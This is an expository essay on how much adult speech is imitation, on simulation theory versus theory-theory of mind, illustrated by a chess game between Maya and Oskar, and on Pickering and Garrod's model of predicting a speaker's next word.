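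Both theories rely on conventions, so most conversations fit either. Mann gives the example of the question "Who is the Secretary of Agriculture now?" A friend may reply by asking why the questioner assumes he would know that, but a pupil in an oral quiz may not. Mann explains the difference by the questioner's goal, which is to get information from the friend but to test the pupil. Wallis could answer that chatting and quizzing are different practices, which anybody can tell apart by looking around the room.

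Another of Mann's examples is harder for Wallis to explain. Someone says that he can't start his car, and the other person asks "Did you buy gas at Cheapgas?" Practice may be enough to recognise a request for help, but this question depends on knowing that bad petrol can stop a car, and it makes sense only as a step towards getting this car going. Wallis leaves some room for this, because he says that people occasionally reason with symbols, as he does when he works out whether he can afford a bottle of whiskey. His account would then cover the routine parts of a conversation, and we would need to measure how large those parts are.

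### Counting set phrases

Linguists have tried to measure how much of adult talk is imitation by counting formulaic language, phrases that people seem to reuse whole, such as "How are you?" or "on the other hand". Conklin and Schmitt (2012), in *The Processing of Formulaic Language*, reviewed counts ranging from 15 per cent of a text to 80 per cent of a short rehearsed speech, and concluded that set phrases make up between a third and a half of what people say and write. In one large collection of speech and writing, recurring strings of words made up about 30 per cent of the conversation and 21 per cent of the academic prose.

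The counts differ so much partly because researchers count different things. Vilkaitė (2016), in *Formulaic language is not all the same*, counted four kinds of phrase in four million words of British conversation, fiction, newspapers and academic writing:

- idiomatic phrases, such as "spill the beans"
- phrasal verbs, such as "give up"
- collocations, which are words that keep company, such as "hard work"
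- lexical bundles, which are strings of three or more words that turn up often, such as "in terms of" or "I think I would".

Together they made up about 41 per cent of the text. Lexical bundles were by far the most common, and idioms, which most people would probably think of first, were much rarer.

A phrase counted as a collocation if it occurred at least five times in the four million words and its words appeared together at least eight times as often as they would by chance (a "mutual information" score of at least 3, on a base-2 log scale). A phrase can pass this test because people copy it from each other, but also because the things it describes often occur together in the world. People would have reason to say "cold water" often even if each of them had to come up with the phrase alone.

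People can use many set phrases and still say different things. In "At the end of the day, I think I would rather paint the boat than sell it", ten of the seventeen words belong to set phrases, but the new information is in the other seven. *Switching Language Modes* reports a brain-scanning experiment in which people talked freely about a topic of their choice. Their monologues consisted mainly of new utterances, such as one about dancing 18 hours a week in aerobics, with some set expressions like "She could talk a mile a minute". This fits the higher counts, because an utterance can be new as a whole and still be full of bundles.

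Speed is better evidence that people pull phrases out of memory whole. Conklin and Schmitt describe Pawley and Syder's argument that speakers can put together only about eight to ten new words at a time, yet say the whole proverb about leading a horse to water without hesitating. In an eye-tracking experiment, native speakers looked at "teeth" for less time at the end of "by the skin of his teeth" than in a sentence about a dentist. Auctioneers and sports commentators, who have to talk fast without stumbling, rely heavily on set phrases.

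A speaker who uses a stock phrase can still be thinking. Conklin and Schmitt's examples include "just looking, thanks", which customers use to turn down a shop assistant's help. The customer didn't make up the phrase, but she uses it because she doesn't want help.

### Picking up a partner's words

People also copy whoever they are talking to, often without noticing. In a study published in 1982, Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter phoned Dutch shops to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers were more likely to say "At five o'clock" if the caller asked "At what time do you close?", and they tended to leave out the "at" if the caller did.

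People also copy each other's grammar. In an experiment by Holly Branigan, Martin Pickering and Alexandra Cleland (2000), participants took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. If the partner had just said something like "the pirate is giving the sailor a cake", the participant was more likely to describe the next picture with that pattern than with the one in "the pirate is giving a cake to the sailor". Pronunciation can shift too. Jennifer Pardo (2006) had pairs of people talk each other through a route on a map, and listeners judged that the partners' pronunciation had become more alike, though the change was modest and varied between pairs.

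People's choice of words depends partly on who their partner is. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) had pairs of people sort pictures. When there were several shoes, people had to say "loafer" to pick one out, and they often kept saying it later, when there was only one shoe and "shoe" would have done. They were more likely to go back to "shoe" with a new partner. They may have been keeping track of what each partner knew, or the familiar partner may simply have reminded them of the word "loafer".

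Convergence is imitation in the strict sense, because speakers phrase something a certain way as a result of hearing someone else phrase it that way. But people mostly copy the form. The shopkeeper may copy "at" from the caller's question, but he can't copy "five o'clock", because the caller phoned to find out the time.

### Passing a sentence along a chain

If people's expectations about what others say influence what they hear, sentences should drift towards typical speech as they pass from one person to the next. *Evaluating models of robust word recognition with serial reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) tested this with an online game of telephone played by 266 people in the United States. Each participant listened to a sentence against background noise, recorded themselves repeating it, and typed what they had said. The next person heard that recording. The game started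 with forty sentences of equal length, and each passed through about 25 people.

One chain began with a sentence about teeth breaking up food by chewing it, which the first few people barely changed. Then somebody said "her teeth ended up breaking", and two people later the sentence was about a key that had broken off in a car. The car became a door and then a lock, which the key eventually opened. The last person said "the key to it is upholding the law".

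Meylan and colleagues explain such changes with Bayes' rule, by which a listener combines the sound she heard with what she expects people to say. Suppose she hears "I bought a" followed by something between "bear" and "pear". The sound is three times as likely if the speaker said "bear" as if he said "pear", but people are twenty times as likely to say that they bought a pear. The odds are then 20 to 3 in favour of "pear", a probability of about 87 per cent. She repeats it as "pear", and the next person hears a clear "pear". Under certain assumptions, a long enough chain would produce each sentence about as often as people expect to hear it, which is close to the definition of a typical speaker. In the experiment, the sentences were still becoming more probable when the chains ended, so the chains hadn't reached that point.

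The pattern of changes fits this explanation. Words were more likely to change if language models gave them a low probability or if they came near the end of a sentence, and less likely to change if they had more syllables. But despite the noise, people repeated 22,482 of the 27,290 words in the analysis (82 per cent) unchanged.

The experiment shows that people fill gaps in what they hear with what people usually say. It is weaker evidence about how they decide what to say themselves, because the participants had nothing to talk about and were only supposed to repeat what they heard. They also couldn't ask questions, whereas in a real conversation somebody would probably have asked what keys had to do with the law.

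### When the familiar answer is wrong

Typical speakers say new things all the time, which rules out the idea that adults play back stored sentences. It doesn't refute Hanson, because someone can put familiar pieces together in a new order without thinking much about them. A better test is a question whose familiar answer is wrong, because a person who follows associations will answer it differently from a person who works it out.

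The child in Mann's dialogue gets a question like this. Rio de Janeiro comes to mind first because it is famous, and he corrects himself when his mother tells him to think. Because he is fictional, we can't tell whether he remembered what his geography book said about Brasilia, or had learnt that "Think about it" means "wrong" and tried the next Brazilian city he could think of.

Psychologists have tested people on such questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Shane Frederick (2005) gave this and two similar questions to about 3,400 people, most of them university students. A third got none right, and only 17 per cent got all three. This supports Hanson's view of exams, at least for questions designed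 to have a tempting wrong answer.

Frederick also looked at what people had scribbled in the margins. Some had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, and nobody had done the reverse. They had apparently checked the sum and seen that it didn't work, since merely swapping one familiar answer for another would probably have produced some changes in the wrong direction. (The puzzle is now so well known that many people give the right answer from memory.) If most speakers in their position say 10 cents, people who correct themselves like this aren't saying what a typical speaker would.

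How much of adult speech is imitation depends on what one counts. Adults learned nearly all their words and grammatical patterns from other people. Ready-made phrases make up perhaps a third to a half of what they say, if one includes strings like "in terms of". These phrases are probably much more common in greetings and small talk, and less common when someone is explaining what is wrong with a car. But none of these figures measures how often people talk without thinking. Hanson may well be right about most polite conversation, where little depends on the answer, but counting phrases can't show this, because someone who has looked at the clouds and someone who is just being polite may both say that it looks like rain.

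## Knowing other minds by simulating them

Maya and Oskar are playing chess. Maya has left a pawn where Oskar's queen can take it. Her bishop guards the pawn from the far corner of the board, where it is easy to miss. If Oskar has overlooked the bishop, he will probably take the pawn and lose his queen. Maya wants to know whether he will, but asking him could alert him to the danger.

Wallis thought that the hungry boy could handle his mother by recognising which familiar practice had started. Doing the same would not help Maya much, because this exact position may never have come up before. She seems to need some idea of what Oskar believes and wants, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people form such ideas.

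### Two ways to predict a move

If theory-theory is right, Maya uses unspoken principles like these examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is that people normally see an object if they look towards it in good conditions. Another is that if people want something and believe that a certain action will get it, they normally decide to do it. Maya noticed that Oskar never looked at the corner, so she infers that he thinks the pawn is free and that he will take it. Some theory-theorists think that children work out such principles as scientists would, by testing guesses against evidence, while others think that many of them are innate.

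In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory. It holds that Maya needs few such principles because she can work out what she would do in Oskar's place. In Gordon's version, her decision-making system runs "off-line", so her pretend decision to take the pawn becomes a prediction about Oskar instead of moving her hand. Alvin Goldman took up the theory in 1989 and became one of its most influential defenders. Supporters of simulation disagree about much of the rest, and Martin Davies (1994) remarked that they are united by what they oppose.

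Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of the idea, explain it with an aeroplane in *Folk Psychology*. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate it from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. Imagining the model in the tunnel won't help unless she already knows how planes behave. But imagining another person's situation might help predict their behaviour, because the person imagining it has a working human mind to experiment on. This would also save effort, since someone who can make decisions has little need to learn and store a theory of decision-making.

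The same method can also explain a move after it is made. If Oskar unexpectedly retreats his queen, Maya can look for beliefs and aims that would have led her to make the same move. She'll usually find several possible explanations, such as that he saw the bishop or that he is planning an attack on the other side. Goldman thought that people choose between such explanations by assuming that the other person is like them, and often don't consider the ones that strike them as unnatural.

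Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person can't do what a bridge does but can think much as another person thinks. Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then be assuming a resemblance to the other person, which is itself a bit of theory. But simulation can depend on that resemblance without the simulator assuming it, because a method can depend on facts its user doesn't know.

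### What makes something a simulation

Theory-theorists don't deny that people imagine things, so simulationists need a definition that separates simulating from theorising. On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in important respects, such as its content or how it feels. If Maya closes her eyes and pictures the board from Oskar's side, her image resembles his visual experience and so counts as a simulation of it.

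But if Maya's image resembles Oskar's experience, his experience also resembles her image, so the definition implies that he is simulating her just by looking at the board. Goldman therefore added the condition that the simulating state must have the function of resembling the other state. Mental images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences don't have the function of resembling mental images.

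Susan Hurley thought Goldman's definition was still too broad. The encyclopedia illustrates her objection with Rosanna, a super-reasoner who knows an enormous amount about vision. Beside the chessboard, Rosanna works out from her theory what Oskar's view must be like, and this reasoning gives her an image just like Maya's. The image resembles Oskar's experience and has the right function, so by Goldman's definition she is simulating him. But she formed it in exactly the way theory-theory describes, so a definition that counts her as a simulator doesn't distinguish between the rival theories.

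Hurley proposed defining simulation as reuse. Oskar uses his visual system for its main job, seeing. On Hurley's definition, Maya simulates Oskar because she reuses her own visual system to form a picture, whereas Rosanna doesn't simulate him because she forms her picture by reasoning.

Goldman pointed out that reuse isn't enough on its own either. If Maya gets bored and pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Oskar studies the board, she is reusing the kind of system he is using, but nobody would say that she is simulating what he sees. The encyclopedia's working definition therefore combines resemblance and reuse. Maya's mental state simulates Oskar's if it resembles his in important respects and comes from reusing the kind of mechanism that produced his. The definition also applies to decisions. Her pretend decision to take the pawn resembles his real one, and she reached it with the system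 she normally uses to choose her own moves.

The encyclopedia credits Heal with a case that makes trouble for the combined definition too. Suppose people have two separate decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and another for imagined ones. Oskar decides to take the pawn with the mechanism for real beliefs. Maya goes through the same steps with the mechanism for imagined ones and reaches the same decision. She hasn't reused anything, so by the combined definition she isn't simulating him, although she seems to be doing just what simulationists had in mind. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism is more economical. They add that people's real beliefs affect their imagined decisions, which would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were sealed off from each other. That is a reason to doubt that people are built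 this way, but it doesn't tell us what to say about Maya if they were. (The same uncertainty arises for anyone who asks whether a language model simulates people.)

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, thinks it is a mistake to make the dispute depend on mechanisms. She imagines disconnecting her own heart and giving it pretend inputs to predict how fast someone else's will beat after three flights of stairs. On Davies's account of tacit knowledge, a person knows a theory if separate parts of her play causal roles that match the roles of the theory's statements in an argument. The heart's size and muscle would play such roles, so anyone who could use her own heart this way would have a theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, anyone who ran her own mind off-line would have a theory of minds, and the two sides would no longer disagree.

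Heal suggests that the real disagreement is about how a person's abilities depend on each other. She thinks the ability to think about thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter. To work out what Oskar will conclude about the position, Maya has to think about the position. Heal allows that people know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but she doubts that anyone has a theory detailed enough to predict what a person will conclude from a particular set of beliefs. That is very plausible for chess, where such a theory would have to include most of what a good player knows. But a theory-theorist can agree that Maya uses her own chess skill to find the tempting move, and say that she needs a principle about minds to infer anything about Oskar from it.

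### From a pretend decision to Oskar's decision

When Maya's pretend decision is to take the pawn, she still has to get from there to a belief about Oskar. Goldman thinks she does it in three stages:

1. She simulates. She pretends to have Oskar's aims and to believe that nothing guards the pawn, and her decision-making system produces a pretend decision to take it.
2. She introspects. She notices this state in her own mind and classifies it as a decision.
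3. She attributes it. She judges that Oskar will decide to take the pawn.

Gordon thinks Maya doesn't need to look inward. He builds on Gareth Evans's observation that people answer questions about their own beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities rather than search your mind for a belief. According to Gordon, Maya can do this on Oskar's behalf. She first becomes Oskar in her imagination, as an actor becomes a character, and then asks whether anything guards the pawn. From his point of view nothing does, so she concludes that he believes the pawn is unguarded.

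Gordon also thinks that Maya often doesn't need the last stage, because imagining being Oskar is already a way of representing his state of mind. Many other philosophers find this hard to accept. They say that taking the pawn in imagination is different from judging that Oskar will take it.

Peter Carruthers has objected to both accounts. If Goldman is right, the ability to introspect should come before the ability to read other minds, and there could be people who introspect normally but can't tell what others think. Carruthers argues that nobody has found either. He also points out that Gordon's method, asking what is the case, works well for beliefs but not for much else. Maya can ask whether the pawn is free and learn what Oskar thinks about it, but no obvious question about the board would reveal whether he intends to take it or is only wondering about it.

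Maya also has to know which beliefs to pretend to have. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon argues that people start by projecting their own view onto the other person and then correct it where it doesn't fit. If you see a puddle in someone's path, you expect him to walk around it because you would, even though you probably haven't collected observations of people and puddles. Gordon says he has no rule for predicting whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race will go around a puddle on the track. He considers his own conflicting wishes to stay dry and to win, and his answer depends on whether it is a practice run or the real race.

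He compares this to video compression, which saves space by storing mainly what changes from one frame to the next. Maya and Oskar see the same pieces, know the same rules and both want to win, so Maya may only have to correct for the bishop. If Oskar's hand then moves towards a different piece, she'll have to correct something else.

### Feeling disgust and recognising it

Simulationists have to show that people simulate and that they understand others by doing so. There is decent evidence that people simulate, at least when they form mental images. Picturing something activates some of the same brain areas as seeing it. People with certain kinds of brain damage don't notice the left half of what is in front of them, and they also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Presumably someone with this condition who pictured the chessboard from Oskar's side would leave out the half she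 includes when she pictures it from her own.

The most robust evidence that people understand others by simulating them comes from emotions. Wicker and colleagues (2003) scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, a small region deep in the brain, responded particularly to both. Researchers in Parma had earlier found something similar for actions. Some of the brain cells that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired when the monkey just watched an experimenter do it. The researchers called these cells mirror neurons.

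Scans and recordings don't show whether the mirroring helps anyone understand what they see, because a brain might recognise disgust in some other way and then produce a faint copy of the feeling. Brain damage provides a better test. If people recognise an emotion by simulating it, those who can no longer feel it should also have trouble recognising it. Goldman and Chandra Sripada (2005) collected several of these paired deficits. For example, people with Huntington's disease, which destroys brain tissue, have difficulty both feeling disgust and seeing it in other people's faces. They can still perceive faces and still know what disgust is, so if they had recognised disgust from that knowledge, they should still be able to.

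That is evidence for simulation, although the disease damages a lot of the brain and may cause each problem separately. Luca Barlassina adds that the same patients can still tell that someone is disgusted from things they see other than the face. He concludes that people recognise disgust partly by simulation and partly from knowledge. These reactions are fast and automatic, and Maya might learn from them that Oskar dislikes his coffee, but not whether he has seen the bishop.

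### Assuming that others know what we know

To predict what Oskar will do, Maya has to set aside her knowledge that the bishop guards the pawn. Goldman thinks this takes effort, because her own beliefs tend to get into the simulation. So if simulation theory is right, people should often wrongly assume that others know what they know. People do often make this mistake, which psychologists call the "curse of knowledge".

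Small children make the mistake in the best-known false-belief task. A doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box, and Sally comes back. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for the ball, most four-year-olds say the basket, but three-year-olds typically say the box, where they know the ball is.

Gordon cited a similar experiment in support of his theory, along with the results of autistic children, who engage in little pretend play. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) found that only 4 of 20 autistic children passed such a task, while 86 per cent of a group with Down's syndrome did. This is roughly what one would expect if predicting other people depends on pretending. Alan Leslie had a different explanation, which fits theory-theory. He suggested that these children have trouble representing any mental state as a mental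 state, whether a belief or a pretence.

Stich and Nichols replied that theory-theory explains the three-year-olds' errors just as well. A child may have learned that people act on their beliefs but not how people come to have false ones, and so may assume that everyone's beliefs match the facts.

They also described experiments in which children make the opposite mistake. Wimmer and colleagues (1988) sat two children at a table with a closed box between them. One child looked inside, or the experimenter whispered to her what was in it. Most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds who watched this said the other child didn't know what was in the box. In a further experiment, children consistently agreed that the other child had looked, but often denied that she knew. They rarely made mistakes about what they themselves knew.

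Slightly older children had the same trouble with inference. Two people saw that a container held only chocolate nuts, and the experimenter then moved something from the container into a bag and told one of them about it. Four-year-olds easily worked out for themselves what must be in the bag, but most of them denied that the other person could know without having seen the move.

This is hard to explain by simulation. A child who imagined herself in the other person's place should get the same answer as she does in her own. The results make sense if children have to learn, one principle at a time, that people find things out by looking, being told and inferring. A simulationist could say that children this young answer such questions without simulating, but would then have to explain what they do instead, and why simulation doesn't help them.

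Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds an actor who hid a toy in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box, sometimes without the actor noticing. When she hadn't noticed, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, as if they had expected her to reach into the green one. Goldman and Jordan suggest that the infants imagine the world as the actor sees it, without judging what she believes. Gordon thinks adults do something similar much of the time.

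### Predicting the price of a lottery ticket

Stich and Nichols based their main argument on mistakes that a simulator shouldn't make. A good model in a wind tunnel will shake at the same speed as the real plane, even if the engineer doesn't know why. Suppose that chess players tend to capture pieces on the right-hand side of the board without realising it. If Maya predicts Oskar's moves using her own decision-making, her predictions should lean to the right too, unlike predictions from a theory that leaves out this habit. So when people fail to predict in others a quirk that they unknowingly share, that is evidence for theory-theory.

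In their first case, shoppers who judged a row of identical garments strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right. Nearly all denied that position had influenced them, and few people who hear about the situation expect that they would favor the right.

The lottery case led to a longer argument. Ellen Langer had sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an office. She let some buyers choose their ticket and assigned tickets to the rest. When she offered to buy the tickets back a few days later, people who had chosen theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Stich described the experiment to large classes of students, and almost nobody predicted the difference.

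Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had based their simulations on the wrong inputs. Each of Langer's buyers knew about only one way of getting a ticket and had owned theirs for days, whereas the students heard about both ways within a minute or two. Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, accepted the criticism and designed a better test. They asked 30 people to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and as a reward entered them in a lottery for $30. Half could choose their ticket. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked how much they would sell it for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $6.29 on average, while the others wanted $1.60, so the effect occurred even without a delay of days.

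Another 77 people watched one of two videos of a man going through this procedure. The videos differed only in the first two minutes, where he either chose a ticket or was given one. Viewers who saw him choose predicted on average that he would ask for $7.82, while those who saw him receive one predicted $9.37, the opposite of the real pattern. Some predictions were absurdly high. When the researchers excluded those above $15, the averages were $4.62 for choosing and $3.47 for receiving, a difference in the right direction but only about a quarter as large as the real one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

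These viewers came from the same population as the people who had set the prices, and they had watched the man take his ticket. If they were using their own decision-making to predict him, it is hard to see why they didn't do better. One reply might be that choosing a ticket makes people attached to it in a way that watching somebody else choose doesn't. But then simulation would fail whenever a decision depends on something that pretending can't reproduce, and people can't easily tell when that is the case.

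Heal responds by limiting what simulation has to explain to the steps in someone's thinking that make sense given what he believes and wants. Choosing a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, so the effect of choosing on the price isn't such a step. Critics find this restriction unprincipled. Still, it fits the chess game, where Maya mainly needs to know what follows from Oskar's view of the board. If Heal is right, though, Maya should expect to be wrong whenever he takes pieces out of habit.

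The viewers were much better at predicting which sentences the man would call grammatical, getting 84 per cent right by the researchers' judgements. Harris had suggested that people make such predictions by asking whether a sentence sounds right to them, and Nichols and colleagues find this quite plausible. So even firm critics of simulation think that people probably use it for some things.

### Using both methods, or neither

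Most researchers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. In Heal's version, we simulate other people's reasoning and use theory for the rest. If Oskar has taken a strong cold remedy, Maya has to know how such drugs affect people to predict what it will do to his play, because she can't work that out by thinking about the position. Others, including Nichols and Stich in later work, give unspoken theory the central role and simulation a supporting one.

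It is often hard to tell whether somebody is simulating or applying a rule. If Maya knows that Oskar always grabs a free pawn, she can infer that he'll grab this one without imagining anything. But rules like this have exceptions. Oskar might leave the pawn alone if he only needed a draw to win the tournament, and Maya can see this although nobody taught her a rule about it. Simulationists say that she notices the exception by imagining herself in his place, so she may be simulating even when she seems to be applying a rule.

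Philosophers known as interactionists, such as Shaun Gallagher, think both sides exaggerate how much people theorize about or simulate other minds. When people are together, they can usually see what others are up to from their faces and movements, and respond directly. If Oskar holds out his hand after the game, Maya can shake it without using a theory or imagining being Oskar. Gallagher also thinks people differ too much for simulation to be reliable, since imagining yourself in someone's situation may only tell you how you would respond to it. Simulationists agree that people often make this mistake, but answer that people see and reason similarly enough for simulation to work most of the time.

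The interactionists may well be right about a large part of daily life, much of which is more like the handshake than the chess game. The pawn example is harder for them to explain, because Oskar is sitting still with his chin in his hand and Maya can't tell from his face whether he has seen the bishop.

### Copying a player's moves

Suppose a boy who doesn't know the rules of chess stands at the next table and copies every move Oskar makes. From across the room, he seems to play just like Oskar. But simulation, as defined, requires similar mental states, and the boy shares only Oskar's moves. When Oskar took a pawn, he wanted it and thought he could take it safely, while the boy just saw a hand move and moved his own. He would copy just as well if Oskar were moving pieces at random.

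In an old trick, somebody who can't play chess challenges two masters by post, playing White in one game and Black in the other, and sends each master the other's moves. Both masters face excellent play, although the person relaying the moves hasn't considered any of the positions.

Maya, on the other hand, simulates Oskar without copying him. She only imagines taking the pawn, and on the real board she guards it.

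Copying can lead to simulating. Gordon thinks that people's habit of mimicking faces and movements may help them work out what others are doing. A boy who copied Oskar's games for years might start to see the board as Oskar does, but he would then be doing more than copying. While he is only copying, if Maya asks him what Oskar would do with the bishop on a different square, he has to wait for Oskar to move.

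## Simulating what someone will say

People may be able to predict a remark by imagining that they are the speaker, just as they might predict a chess move by imagining that they are the player. A listener who has heard half a sentence might silently say it along with the speaker and then finish it herself, which would be both imitating and simulating him. Philosophers first used a similar idea to explain how people report what others say, and psychologists later built a detailed model of listening around it.

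### Playing the speaker's part

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine compared two ways of reporting speech. Suppose a plumber looks under a sink and says "That's had it". The owner can quote him directly by repeating his words, even if she doesn't understand them, almost as she might report a bird call. Or she can tell her husband that the plumber thinks the pipe needs replacing, although the plumber mentioned neither a pipe nor replacing anything. According to Quine, this second kind of report is "an essentially dramatic act", in which she imagines herself in the plumber's state of mind and says what would come naturally to her in that state.

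Quine thought that people attribute beliefs and wishes, even to animals, by imagining themselves in the other's place and saying what they would say there. For example, a person can imagine being a mouse that fears there is a cat behind the door, and put that fear into English, even though mice can't speak.

Anyone who plays a part has to decide how much of the real situation to keep. Quine gave the example of Caesar commanding in a modern war, where we could say that he would use the atom bomb or that he would use catapults. Which sounds right depends on whether we imagine Caesar with modern knowledge or with his own. Reports of speech and belief have a similar problem, so Quine thought some were better than others but that no strict standard applied to them. He wanted to keep them out of the most exact scientific descriptions but was happy to use them in daily life. He wrote this 26 years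 before Gordon and Heal proposed simulation theory, and he offered no experiments.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, proposed in 1968 that "Galileo said that the earth moves" amounts to two sentences, "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The reporter utters the second sentence herself, and uses the word "that" to point to it as saying the same thing Galileo did. This would explain some puzzles about the logic of such reports, but according to *Indirect quotation* (Lepore, 1998), it has not been generally accepted.

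Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig (1990) argued that quoting someone directly is a demonstration, like showing a friend how an uncle limps. The friend knows the limp is part of the demonstration and the shoes aren't. Similarly, the owner of the sink might copy the plumber's gloomy tone and sigh, but not his accent, and perhaps not even his exact words. Their account also explains how people can quote things that aren't words, as when somebody says "the engine went" and then makes a noise.

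If a quotation demonstrates how someone spoke, readers might hear a voice when they read it. Bo Yao, Pascal Belin and Christoph Scheepers (2011) scanned people's brains while they silently read short stories. Areas of the auditory cortex that respond especially to voices were more active when the stories contained direct speech, such as *Mary said: "I'm hungry"*, than when they contained indirect speech, such as *Mary said that she was hungry*. In another study, Yao and Scheepers wrote stories that implied a character was speaking quickly or slowly. The implied speed affected how fast people read the character's words, both silently and aloud, when the story quoted them directly but not when it reported them indirectly.

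So readers do seem to imagine the voice. But they can understand that Mary was hungry from either version, so they probably don't need the voice to understand the sentence. Imagining it may just make the sentence more vivid.

### Predicting a sentence as if saying it

In *An integrated theory of language production and comprehension* (2013), Pickering and Garrod proposed that listeners predict what others will say by using their own ability to speak. They borrowed the mechanism from research on how the brain controls movement.

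When you reach for a cup, the sensations from your hand come back too slowly to guide it. On this theory, the brain therefore has a forward model, which uses a copy of the command sent to the muscles to calculate where the hand will be and what that will feel like. Pickering and Garrod compare it to a sailor who marks on his chart where he should be at noon and works out what his sextant should read there. If the actual reading is different, a current may have pushed him off course. Forward models would also explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the brain can predict the sensation and discount it.

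There is good evidence that speakers do something like this with sounds. Heinks-Maldonado and colleagues (2006) found that an early brain response to sound was weaker when people heard their own voice normally as they spoke than when its pitch was shifted. The shifted speech didn't cause the stronger response when people only listened to a recording, so the mismatch with what they expected to hear seems to have mattered. Tourville and colleagues (2008) distorted a vowel in what people heard of their own speech, and the speakers began to compensate within about a tenth of a second, too fast to have listened to the word, noticed the problem and planned a correction. However, Alario and Hamamé pointed out in a commentary on the model that such experiments use very simple speech. They don't show that speakers also make forward models of grammar and meaning, as Pickering and Garrod suppose.

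To apply this to listening, Pickering and Garrod imagine a boy who has just got a toy airplane and a girl who has just got a kite. The girl says "I want to go out and fly the", and the boy predicts the next word as follows:

1. He covertly imitates what he has heard. He represents her words and grammar so far as if he were saying them himself.
2. He recovers her intention. He works backwards from the words to the message that would have led him to say them, which is that she wants to play outside with her present.
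3. He adjusts for the differences between them. If he had started this sentence, he would have ended it with "airplane", but her present is a kite. He may also have to allow for differences in how they speak.
4. He runs his forward model on the next part of her message. It predicts a noun that means a kite and begins with a "k" sound.
5. He compares this prediction with what she says. If she says "kite", he has understood her with little effort and may already be looking at it. If she says "drone", he has to reconsider what she had in mind.

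The second and third steps are a single step in the model, because the boy uses what he knows about the girl while working out her intention. This step is also the hardest to explain, because many different intentions can lead to the same words. Two of the commentators doubted that a method designed for arm movements could identify the right one. Pickering and Garrod weren't convinced that speech is any harder in this respect than other human action, but they left the question to future research.

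The forward model is useful only if it is quick. By one estimate, getting from an idea to pronouncing a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, so a listener who went through the whole process would often finish after the speaker. Pickering and Garrod think that forward models save time by leaving things out. The boy's forward model might include the first sound of "kite" but not how to move his tongue to make it.

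This differs from Goldman's theory, in which people run their ordinary decision-making off-line. Goldman's method may work for a chess player with ten minutes to think, but Pickering and Garrod consider it too slow for conversation. The boy is still simulating in the sense that he predicts her speech by reusing the forward model he uses for his own. But that forward model is a simplified model of speaking, and Pickering and Garrod suggest that part of it could work like looking up sounds in a table, which theory-theorists might reasonably see as compatible with their own view.

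The boy may also make the third adjustment badly and expect "airplane" because he is thinking about airplanes himself. Pickering and Garrod accept that listeners have such egocentric biases, which resemble the uncorrected projections Gordon describes.

### Learned associations

The boy could also predict "kite" without imagining that he is speaking, if he has heard it after "fly the" many times. Pickering and Garrod call this prediction-by-association and think people use it alongside prediction-by-simulation. It draws on experience of hearing others, and it also works for things that don't talk. Someone on a beach can predict the sound of a wave hitting the rocks because she has heard other waves hit them.

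Pickering and Garrod expect people to rely more on simulation when the speaker is similar to them, and in conversation, where they have to be ready to speak anyway. They expect people to rely more on association when the speaker is a small child or a foreigner, and when reading.

Yoon and Brown-Schmidt asked in another commentary why anyone needs both methods. A person who relies on association can also take into account who is speaking and what the speaker knows. For example, he may have learned that children with new kites talk about kites. Pickering and Garrod replied that simulation, unlike association, uses the speaker's intention, so its predictions can fit the particular situation better. This difference is real but hard to detect from outside, because an association that draws on enough details of the situation could lead to the same prediction.

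Better evidence comes from people finishing each other's sentences. Pickering and Garrod quote a conversation in which A says "I'm afraid I burnt the kitchen ceiling". B begins to ask "But have you", and A interrupts with "burned myself? Fortunately not." A might have predicted the next word by association, but would still have had to prepare to say it. If A had already used the speaking system to work out B's message, much of that preparation was done. A also said "myself", where B would have said "yourself", which suggests A had grasped what B wanted to know and wasn't just continuing a familiar string of words.

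It doesn't prove that A simulated B, though. A had just mentioned a fire, and people usually ask "have you hurt yourself?" next. Wallis would presumably say that A recognised a familiar practice.

### Expecting a kite

To find out whether people predict words, researchers often measure brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word, the electrodes record a negative wave called the N400, which is larger for unexpected words. Most people asked to complete "Don't touch the wet" say "paint", so "dog" would produce a larger N400 there than "paint" would.

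This alone isn't evidence of prediction, because the reader may have had no expectations and only found "dog" harder to fit into the sentence once she saw it. *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005) avoids this problem by using sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", which 86 per cent of people continued with "a". When the sentence included the "a", 89 per cent continued with "kite". The boy could also fly "an airplane". Since "a" and "an" mean the same thing, "an" shouldn't be harder to fit into the sentence than "a", unless the reader already expects a word that starts with a consonant.

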